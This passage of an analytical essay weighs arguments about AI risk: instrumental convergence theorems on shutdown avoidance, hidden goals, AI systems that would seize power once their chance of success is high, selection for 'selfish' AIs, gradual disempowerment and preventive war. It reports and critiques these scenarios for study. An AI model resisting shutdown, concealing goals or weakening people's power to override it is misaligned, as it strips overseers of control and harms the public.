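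But defenders can hand over only part of their work to AI. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that more intelligence can't "hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Suppose a government needs 24 months to respond to a new danger, 12 for research and drafting and 12 for consultation and votes. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the response takes 13.2 months. Even if AI did that part instantly, the response would still take 12 months, half the original time.

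A government could also shorten the consultation, or authorize officials in advance to act when an AI model passes a given test. Both would help, but they would weaken consultation, which is one way governments find their mistakes and the public gets a say. Letting AI systems make the decisions would remove the delay, but would also cause the loss of control described in the argument, unless people had good reason to trust the systems.

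Anthropic's monitoring is an example of this division of labour. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. This lets a few people oversee a large amount of work if the monitors pick the right records, but the reviewers may never find out about serious cases that the monitors miss.

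### If takeoff takes decades

Most of the argument weakens if takeoff takes decades. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubled every three years, lawmakers who needed 39 months would face one doubling instead of ten. Regulators could try a rule, study the results and try again before the systems had changed much. Cunningham and colleagues also expect a slower pace to leave more time for technical safeguards and create smaller gaps in power between companies and between countries.

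The argument about AI systems speeding up their own development is a speed argument if people can repair the resulting damage. If they can't, as with extinction or lock-in (an arrangement that nobody can undo in practice), the argument is path-dependent, because the pace of development affects whether safeguards are ready before the irreversible step.

A slow takeoff would not change how fast AI systems act once they are in use. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. Giving each decision one second of human attention would take over 1,600 people working full-time. Even after decades of adjustment, people would have to leave nearly all such decisions to machines, so this part of the argument is about the end state. How dangerous that would be depends on the machines' goals.

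## AI systems with goals that conflict with human ones

An AI system can be dangerous without having a hostile goal. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more if it has more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. The classic argument for AI catastrophe generalizes from cases like this. If capable systems with almost any goal would seek resources and resist interference, a world that contains them will settle into a state that is bad for people, who need the same resources.

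### From harmless goals to harmful means

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals would still do harm unless people designed them carefully. He described several "drives", such as self-improvement, that would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) bases the argument on two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system won't care about people just because it is intelligent. The second, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, and would tend to protect their present goals. For example, a system that makes paperclips has a reason to prevent anyone from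 reprogramming it to get rid of paperclips, because the world would probably end up with fewer of them.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument in three steps before criticizing it. First, superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future, either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

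The argument works with either version of the last step, so it doesn't require a fast takeoff. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) includes rapid self-improvement in its reconstruction of the argument, but only to explain how AI systems become far more capable than people. A system that took fifty years to become that capable would have the same advantage.

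### A theorem about keeping options open

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, was an early attempt to turn this reasoning into mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and earns a fixed reward in each. The agent is *optimal*, meaning it always follows a plan that earns the most reward. For their result about shutdown, they also assume that the agent maximizes its average reward in the very long run, so rewards along the way don't matter.

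Suppose such an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or stay on and choose one of three permanent activities: gardening, chess or mining. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states, and each represents a different goal.

| First move | Where the agent can end up | Goals for which this move is best |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Off | 6 of 24 |
| Stay on | Gardening, chess or mining | 18 of 24 |

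The proof takes any goal for which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards for shutdown and gardening, which makes staying on best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. With 99 activities instead of three, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a hundred. Turner and colleagues prove the same majority result wherever one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, provided neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. However the rewards are set, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

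They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the present state, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state on, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step compared with the one before it, and E is the average over possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can still choose among three activities has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

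The theorem counts goals without showing how likely a real AI system is to have each one. By the same count, avoiding gardening is best for 18 of the 24 goals, so the result on its own has little to do with a will to live. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they do not say when dangerous power-seeking could become plausible.

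Real systems are rarely optimal and see only part of their surroundings. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the theory to less capable decision-makers that are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing a setting can redirect them towards other outcomes. But in 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the original work, calling it technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a very unrealistic picture of rewards. Rewards strengthen some kinds of behaviour during training, but the resulting system may not have reward as a goal.

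### What random goals can predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards keeping its present desires, towards leaving less to chance, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

In one of Gallow's examples, the system sees a new prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and it cares only about which one it gets, it will take the first only if it likes that one best, so it has an 80% chance of waiting. This resembles the shutdown example, but the option that leaves more choices open isn't always the one that keeps the system alive. Suppose the system can repeatedly choose between playing Russian roulette and a safe option that ends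 the game. With a limit of ten rounds, ten of its eleven possible plans begin with roulette, so a system equally likely to choose any of the eleven would probably risk its life in the first round.

Gallow also proves that a system with random desires is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. This is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it looks, because many plans can share a first step. If a system is equally likely to choose any of a hundred plans, and 99 of them begin by securing a power supply, there is a 99% chance that it will start by securing one, even though each plan has only a 1% chance. Any such prediction about a real system depends on which decisions it will face, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions.

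Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it whatever the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity.

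Thorstad also shows how easily the count of goals can change. He replaces the single "off" state in the shutdown example with Dreamland, a place the system can never leave. Dreamland has nine states, in each of which the system harmlessly counts a different kind of sheep. Nine of the twelve possible final states are now in Dreamland, so three-quarters of goals favour going there. If real systems would behave this way, designers could remove the threat by offering them a Dreamland. If they would instead treat the nine states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also undermines the original result about shutdown.

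People who accept instrumental convergence can reply that most useful AI systems will have goals that require acting on the outside world. That reply is sensible, but it relies on a claim about the goals training produces, and the theorem doesn't prove that claim.

His remaining objection is that reassigning an agent's values doesn't show that it could easily have had those other values. Most ways of reassigning a kind person's values would make that person favour some crime, but the person isn't kind by luck, because upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Training might do the same for an AI system.

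### When seeking power would pay

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, each with some probability, and proves that power in this sense is a convergent goal. But many positions can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

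Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers A, where it can rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers B, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

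This problem disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain can do at least as well as it could from any other position. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for systems with a good chance of near-absolute power. It predicts much less where many parties keep one another in check, though competition between AI systems could still gradually reduce human influence in other ways.

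Even then, an attempt has to be worth the risk. Suppose a system values complete success at 1, failure at 0 and its present prospects at v. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is greater than v. A system that already expects to get 90% of what it wants needs more than a 90% chance of success, while one that expects to get 10% needs only more than a 10% chance. Greater capability raises the chance of success, whether it developed quickly or slowly.

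Grace gives several reasons to think the chance of success could stay low. People get most of their power from society's accumulated knowledge and from cooperating with others, and much less from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptional mathematician John von Neumann among them. So a single AI system somewhat more intelligent than a person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. But Grace thinks AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating, so the argument is much weaker for a million copies working together.

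She also doubts that useful systems must pursue goals so relentlessly. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a huge number of learned reactions, without looking for new ways to make houses tidy or trying to control the electricity grid. Even a system that does plan may have only near-term goals. A system trying to win a timed chess game, for example, has no reason to spend a decade gathering computers.

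Companies might still prefer systems with longer-term goals, because they can delegate more to them. Grace replies that companies also want to avoid destructive side effects, so the most profitable system may be less single-minded. Companies have this incentive only to the extent that they bear the costs of the side effects, and Grace expects the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society.

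### How far goals can go wrong

People disagree about values too, yet one person's ideal future might be quite acceptable to another. An AI system therefore doesn't need to match human values perfectly, but nobody knows how close it needs to be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human value is "fragile", because leaving out one part, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, a mistake that AI systems trained on many photographs almost never make. They may likewise learn values well enough without anyone writing a complete list.

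This analogy works less well if a system can learn what people want to see and hide its real goals. People can judge a generated face by looking at it, but good behaviour in training doesn't reveal why a system behaves well. Grace acknowledges that a system that only pretended to share human values could have almost any goals.

Thorstad is less worried, because the known examples of badly mistaken goals mostly involve simple systems. One program trained to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys for their own sake and ignore the chests. Language models understand instructions much better. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

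A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do in the middle of a task, though. The orthogonality thesis also allows for a system that understands what people want without having the same goals.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that small errors in goals aren't enough for a catastrophe. A system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but harmlessly. A system would accept the disempowerment of humanity only if it cared far too little about that outcome, or valued something else so highly that getting it outweighed the harm.

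### Succeeding on the first attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that success in controlling weak AI systems provides little reassurance about stronger ones. While AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people can study their failures and try again. Once a system is strong enough, a serious failure leaves nobody to try again, so the methods for controlling it have to work the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test it thoroughly on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and they can't bring it back for repairs.

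This is a step risk, so delay reduces it only if somebody learns something useful in the meantime.

The opposing view is that people will learn a great deal from earlier systems. If progress is as gradual as Christiano predicted, engineers can correct many mistakes while the consequences are still small.

The chance of avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on how many dangerous flaws appear early, in weaker systems. Suppose a far stronger system would have 20 flaws, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody fixes it. If none are fixed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If 15 of them also appear in weaker systems and engineers fix those, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The other five appear only in the stronger system, so more work on weaker systems can't fix them unless researchers find a way to predict them.

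A flaw might stay hidden if an AI system would try to seize power only with a better than 50% chance of success. While its chance is 1%, it has no reason to try. Its behaviour could look equally good through ten generations of gradual improvement and then change in the eleventh, once its chance passes 50%.

If AI systems with conflicting goals control the world's resources, the harm remains after the change is over. People can't solve the problem by adapting, because they no longer have the power to change anything. It is harder to say whether slower change would prevent the harm. The core argument includes no claim about speed, but a slower pace would give safety researchers more time before AI systems take control.

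Suppose researchers can fix one of the 15 visible flaws each year. If the far stronger system arrives in five years, 15 of the 20 flaws remain and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 21%. If it arrives in fifteen years, only the five flaws that aren't visible remain and the chance is 59%. Up to that point the argument is path-dependent, because delay improves the odds. Waiting thirty years still leaves the chance at 59%, so the danger from those five flaws is an end-state problem.

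## Gradual loss of human influence through competition

People could lose control of the future without any AI system trying to take it. Companies, governments and audiences could hand decisions to AI one after another because it makes them faster or more cheaply, until hardly any important decision depends on a person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this process could permanently deprive humanity of influence even if AI improves only in small steps.

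### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

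AI could remove the need for human labor, which gives people influence over companies and states. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and they spend their wages on things they want, which gives other companies a reason to make those things. If machines do the work, companies can grow by selling to one another. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to avoid alienating too many of them, but unhappy citizens are less of a threat to it if AI provides the revenue and the security forces. Governments funded by oil are a partial precedent. Many give their citizens little say, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil.

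Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that killed or impoverished its followers was therefore at a disadvantage. That disadvantage shrinks once AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves.

Deliberate human control would weaken at the same time, because workers can't exert pressure by striking if nobody needs their labor. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, such as addictive products, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

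The claim that societies look after people because they need them is open to question, since rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and most of the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive their own later. If nobody worked, people would have only the vote to protect them.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that trouble in one system spreads to the others. Wealth buys political influence, laws affect who gets wealthy, and culture affects what voters and customers want. Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how people tend to respond to a threat in one system by relying on another. If they are told that AI may destroy their economic power, they expect the state to redistribute income. If they are told that the state may stop caring about them, they expect democratic culture to prevent it,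 and if they are told that culture may drift, they look to the economy or the state. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all three systems are coming to depend less on people at the same time.

If each of the three systems had a 20% chance of failing people, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8% if the failures were independent and 20% if a single cause made them all fail together.

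This process requires only that AI eventually becomes the better choice for most roles, not a sudden leap in ability or an AI system with hostile goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the build-up of many local decisions to delegate, often sensible ones. Humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives, so nobody is responsible for tracking the combined effect of these decisions and objecting to it.

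### Selection among AI systems

Competition gives organizations a reason to keep delegating work to AI even if their leaders would rather stop. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines managers who check an AI system's work carefully at first. After months without a mistake, they drop the checks to save money. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones and give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that delegate in this way.

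Hendrycks then applies Darwin's theory to the AI systems themselves. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs individuals that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions without DNA, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

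Hendrycks expects the winners to be "selfish", meaning that they spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and also has some profitable illegal options. If it earns more, other companies will copy it.

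But selection favours whatever the selector rewards. Dog breeders produced tame dogs by choosing which dogs to breed, and customers and regulators could favour honest AI systems in the same way. Hendrycks gives two reasons to doubt this. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as a useful one, and people will have less influence over each new generation once AI systems design their own successors. The argument is therefore strongest where buyers can't check what they are getting. A company soon notices if its accounting software makes arithmetic errors, but it may never find out that its AI adviser flatters the board.

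Slower progress doesn't weaken the selection argument much. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the time they take. If the pressures stay the same, AI systems should end up equally selfish after a thousand generations, whether those take ten years or a hundred.

### From 1% of a market to half

Suppose firms that let AI make their decisions start with 1% of a market, and people run the rest. If the AI-run firms outgrow their rivals by 2% a year, the ratio of their sales to their rivals' sales also rises by 2% a year. It starts at 1/99 and reaches 1 when they have half the market. If *g* is the yearly growth advantage, this takes

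ln 99 / ln(1 + *g*)

years, or about 230 years at 2%. At 20% it takes about 25. In both cases the AI-run firms need the same time again to get from half the market to 99%.

A firm that puts people back in charge at that point grows more slowly than its rivals and shrinks to nothing. The result is therefore an equilibrium, even if every owner and customer would prefer the old arrangement. A change nine times slower would reach the same equilibrium, so this is an end-state argument by both the slowing and settling tests.

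However, the calculation assumes that the advantage never changes. An advantage of 2% a year would have to last about 230 years, through every war, revolution and change in the law. The slow version of the argument therefore relies on a stronger assumption than the fast one.

The advantage might also shrink as AI-run firms become more common, for instance because some customers will pay extra to deal with people. Suppose it starts at 20%, falls steadily as the AI-run firms' share grows, and reaches zero at 60% of the market. AI-run firms would then gain share until they reached 60%, and would lose share if they went above it. The market would therefore settle at 60%, which is also an equilibrium but a much less worrying one, since people go on running the other 40%.

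### Whether anyone would still be in charge

Market share is a poor measure of human influence, because people could own the AI-run firms. Davidson raises this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money can also decide which culture sells. In these rough notes, Davidson guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either a few people ending up with nearly all the power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

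Davidson also doubts that handing over decisions to AI is bad in itself. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and they might get more of what they want from AI systems that reliably served them.

Kulveit replies that the systems may be serving somebody else. A powerful company or government, rather than an individual, will probably build the most capable ones. By then, weaker AI systems will already have made people less relevant inside those organizations, which will affect what the organizations want from their AI. For example, a system could faithfully serve a ministry even though the minister no longer makes any decisions as a result.

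Ownership can become a formality in the same way. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends the money. The owners of an AI-run economy might be in a similar position, especially since they would depend on the state to enforce their property rights. But the comparison gives some reason to doubt that they would lose power smoothly and unnoticed, because English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

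It is harder to explain why the most powerful people would let themselves lose influence. Davidson notes that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them. But a chief executive who keeps making decisions that competitors have delegated to AI may soon lose the job.

Davidson also sketches how the loss of power could spread to everyone. In this scenario, about twenty companies develop leading AI models, and hundreds more adapt and sell them. People who profit from letting slightly misaligned systems pursue their own ends come to believe that this is harmless or even good. Sceptics use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so competition shifts wealth and influence towards people who hold this belief.

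Even so, people may be able to regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way of reversing it, such as overruling an AI system, replacing it or reforming the institutions that use it.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could lose these abilities. Each visible crisis takes money and experts away from long-term work, so the government relies more on AI, and its own staff get less practice. Once human skill falls below some threshold, rebuilding it costs more than the government is willing to spend. Elections continue, but nobody in office can question what the AI systems recommend.

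### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička finds that in both Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy are likely to organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. This time, many of the affected workers are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing.

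Jedlička also expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy to produce different results from the more permissive approach in the United States. Some people may become attached to AI companions, while others resent systems that watch or restrict them. Jedlička can imagine a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, in open conflict with "anti-AI radicals".

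Fear of advanced AI could change the course of events before the technology arrives, a break that Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Expectations can affect outcomes, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to stop it, which would make the prediction false.

This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but the historical cases show only that people resist and provide little evidence about whether they succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Failed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any upheaval. Jedlička also accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

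If Kulveit and colleagues are right, future movements may lack power that past ones had. Nineteenth-century workers could stop the factories, and governments needed them as soldiers. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces would prevent a revolution. The countries that resist most successfully might also fall behind those that don't, which would repeat the problem of the market example on a larger scale.

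Resistance therefore has to succeed while people still have bargaining power, so the speed of change matters again. In the market example, suppose people begin to organize when AI-run firms reach 20% of the market, and they need thirty years to change the law.

| Yearly growth advantage of AI-run firms | Years from 1% to half the market | Their share when the law changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 31% |
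| 5% | 94 | 52% |
| 10% | 48 | 81% |
| 20% | 25 | 98% |

At 2% a year, the new law affects less than a third of the market. At 20%, hardly any human-run firms are left to protect, and few people may still know how to run one. If people can resist effectively, the argument is path-dependent, because the pace of change affects whether they act in time. If they can't, perhaps because AI-run security forces can defeat any revolt, the argument is about the end state.

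Davidson takes a similar view to Jedlička's and thinks most work can wait. He expects people to understand a gradual loss of influence better as it unfolds, and to be able to use powerful AI to respond. This is plausible if the change is slow and visible, but a slow change may give nobody a reason to act. In the 2% case, AI-run firms would grow from 20% to about 36% of the market over a forty-year career, less than half a percentage point a year.

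### Measuring human influence

Good measurements would help people notice such changes sooner. If AI-run firms have a 5% advantage and people start organizing when those firms hold 10% of the market instead of 20%, the firms hold 32% of it when the law changes instead of 52%.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing measures of human influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes one for culture, with four components. One component falls as AI produces more of the culture. Another is the share of decisions about what audiences see that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight on channels that reach more people. A third compares the time people spend socializing with one another to the time they spend socializing with AI.

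The last component measures whether AI-generated culture is as varied as human culture:

diversity = min(1, S_AI / S_base)

Here S is *entropy*, which is higher when works are spread more evenly over more categories, such as languages or artistic traditions. If a country's human culture is spread evenly over 16 traditions, its entropy is 4 bits. If AI-generated works are spread evenly over four of those traditions, their entropy is 2 bits, and the diversity score is 0.5. A high score wouldn't show that people had any influence, since AI systems could produce extremely varied culture without human involvement. Combining the four components into a single number would therefore be risky.

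"Meaningful" oversight is also hard to define. In *Memetic Capture*, it requires a person who has the authority to override the algorithm and does so more often than some minimum rate. A company could meet that standard by overriding trivial recommendations, while a careful editor might fail it because a very good algorithm rarely needs overriding.

Some evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first systematic, large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. In some conversations, the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that involved the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Other users treated the assistant as an authority figure. Conversations that could disempower people became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the cause is uncertain. People who leave feedback may not be typical,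 and their habits may have changed.

The study measures whether individuals keep accurate beliefs and make their own decisions, not whether people collectively control an economy or a state. Independent-minded citizens could still have little influence over a government that doesn't need them. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is closer to the right kind of measurement, though it covers only one company.

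### Reserving roles for people

A government could require a person to make certain decisions, such as sentencing criminals or declaring war. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight but regard such measures as stopgaps, because organizations that follow them may lose out to those that don't.

Film and television writers have already won protection of this sort. Jedlička mentions the Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 strike ended with a contract that restricts how studios can use AI. Organized workers can therefore protect their roles for a while. But the studios still needed writers when they signed the contract, and it does not bind producers who have no agreement with the union.

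A legal role doesn't guarantee real influence either. If an official has to approve or reject 960 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, each gets 30 seconds. The official will probably approve nearly all of them, and anyone who rejects many will fall behind.

Sahoo would reserve some high-impact decisions for human deliberation without an AI recommendation, even if people decide less well, because they lose the ability to govern if they stop practising. Airlines have a comparable reason to make pilots practise flying by hand, even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Sahoo would also have a constitution protect the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems, so that governments couldn't spend the money on the latest crisis.

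Sahoo's simulation provides weak evidence that milder measures are not enough. With no countermeasures, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. If people can formally contest AI decisions and the government has to give some weight to long-term consequences, it still reaches that point, but in 25 to 35 years. These times depend on rates Sahoo chose rather than measured, so they are not a forecast. The simulation shows how a measure could look successful for decades without changing the end state. Sahoo does not report a similar test of the stronger measures.

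### Removing the penalty for keeping people

Reserved roles would last longer if keeping them didn't put anyone at a disadvantage. In the market example, a tax that exactly cancelled the AI-run firms' growth advantage would keep their market share at 1% indefinitely. A tax that only cut the advantage from 20% to 2% would still let them reach half the market, but about two centuries later than without the tax.

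An agreement that leaves some firms out has the same weakness. Suppose firms with 90% of a world market agree to keep people in charge, while the other 10% hand their decisions to AI. The outsiders would have half the market after 12 years if their advantage were 20%, or after 111 years if it were 2%. To prevent this, the members would have to recruit the outsiders or restrict trade with them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see a need for international coordination. Hendrycks thinks such coordination could stop selection from taking over, but calls the degree required unprecedented.

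Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they will deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two rivals each earn 3 a year if both keep people in charge and 1 if both delegate everything to AI. A rival that delegates alone earns 5 until the other finds out and does the same. If that takes a year, the rival that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only for a rival that cares little about the future. But if the cheating stays hidden for ten years, the rival gains 20 before it loses anything. An agreement to keep people in charge would therefore depend on good measurements of who has delegated what.

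The evidence that such agreements can work is mostly indirect. One of Jedlička's examples is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. It shows that a national law can end a commercial contest. However, a railway benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbours, while a firm would benefit from secretly breaking a rule that made every firm keep slower human managers. Parliament also had authority over all the railway companies, and no equivalent body has authority over competing states.

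Removing competition might not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals could bring about the same end state, even if its goal is human welfare. People who can override the system sometimes block actions that it calculates would help them, so it has a reason to weaken their power to override it. A goal defined only by welfare penalizes this only slightly, because people might stay healthy and prosperous after losing control. An agreement among competitors would leave that incentive in place, unless the system's designers also made it value people's ability to overrule it.

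## War during a rapid shift of power between states

A state that expects to lose its lead may start a war while it can still win, a danger mostly absent from competition between companies. In the standard theory, the risk of war depends on how quickly power shifts, and AI could shift it unusually quickly if it transformed armies and economies within a few years.

### Why promises don't prevent the war

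War is puzzling if leaders are rational. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so some way of dividing what is at stake would normally leave both sides better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons why they might fight anyway. States bluff about their strength and resolve, and no court or police force can make them keep their promises, which is known as the *commitment problem*.

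A rising state can promise to be generous once it is stronger, but by then it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it may attack even when both states understand each other perfectly. Fearon stresses that it attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, whether or not it expects the other side to invade.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as the income from a shipping route. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. A war would settle ownership for good but cost the declining state 0.1 a year. That state would win 60% of the time if it fought now, but only 30% from next year on. Fighting now is worth

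(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 5.0

If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the entire prize. From next year, fighting would bring the declining state only 0.2 a year, so the rising state need not offer more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 2.8

The declining state attacks, although both states would have preferred a deal. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1 a year, the rising state can expect 0.3 a year from fighting now, and the declining state can expect 0.5. Both would do better with a permanent split that gave the rising state 0.4 and the declining state 0.6. The deal fails because the rising state would demand more next year.

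Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for war. War breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two states together save by keeping the peace. For example, a declining state might expect 5.0 from fighting now and a rising state 3.0, out of a total of 10, so peace saves 2.0. By next year the rising state could expect 6.0 from a war, which is worth 5.4 today. That is a gain of 2.4, more than the 2.0 that peace saves, so war is rational for the declining state even if the rising state is willing to give up everything that peace saves. If the declining state waited, it would receive 0.4 a year after the shift, and waiting would be worth 4.6 in total, less than the 5.0 it can expect from fighting now.

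### The same shift in smaller steps

Now suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 30% in five yearly steps.

| Year | Chance of winning | Value of fighting | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5.000 | 5.005 |
| 2 | 54.5% | 4.450 | 4.465 |
| 3 | 48.5% | 3.850 | 3.880 |
| 4 | 42% | 3.200 | 3.250 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.500 | 2.800 |
| 6 onwards | 30% | 2.000 | 2.800 |

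In every year, waiting is now better than fighting. To keep the peace, the rising state has to hand over at least 95% of the prize in each of the first four years and 70% in the fifth. It still gets 5.0 overall, compared with 3.0 from a war.

The size of each step matters. If the chance fell by an equal six points a year, waiting would be worth 4.96 in the first year, just too little to prevent war. With these costs, the largest fall the declining state will tolerate in a year is

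(1.1 − *p*) / 9

where *p* is its present chance of winning. This is 5.6 percentage points at 60% but only 2.2 points at 90%. A state that is nearly certain to win already expects most of the prize from fighting, so even the whole prize for a year is little compensation for getting weaker.

Slow change is therefore not always safe. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause a preventive war, sometimes after a delay. In the example, a state that starts at 90% and loses three points a year would attack in the first year, even though it would take twenty years to fall to 30%.

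Slower change also doesn't alter where the states end up. Whether its chance of winning falls to 30% over one year or five, the declining state ends up with about 0.2 a year, down from the 0.5 it could have insisted on before. The risk of war therefore depends on the speed of change, but the loss of influence that the war was meant to prevent depends on where things settle.

### Evidence from 1914 and from the laboratory

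Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia would push harder in the Balkans once its army had grown further, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. But Fearon thinks this fear only made Germany more willing to risk a war, since its leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

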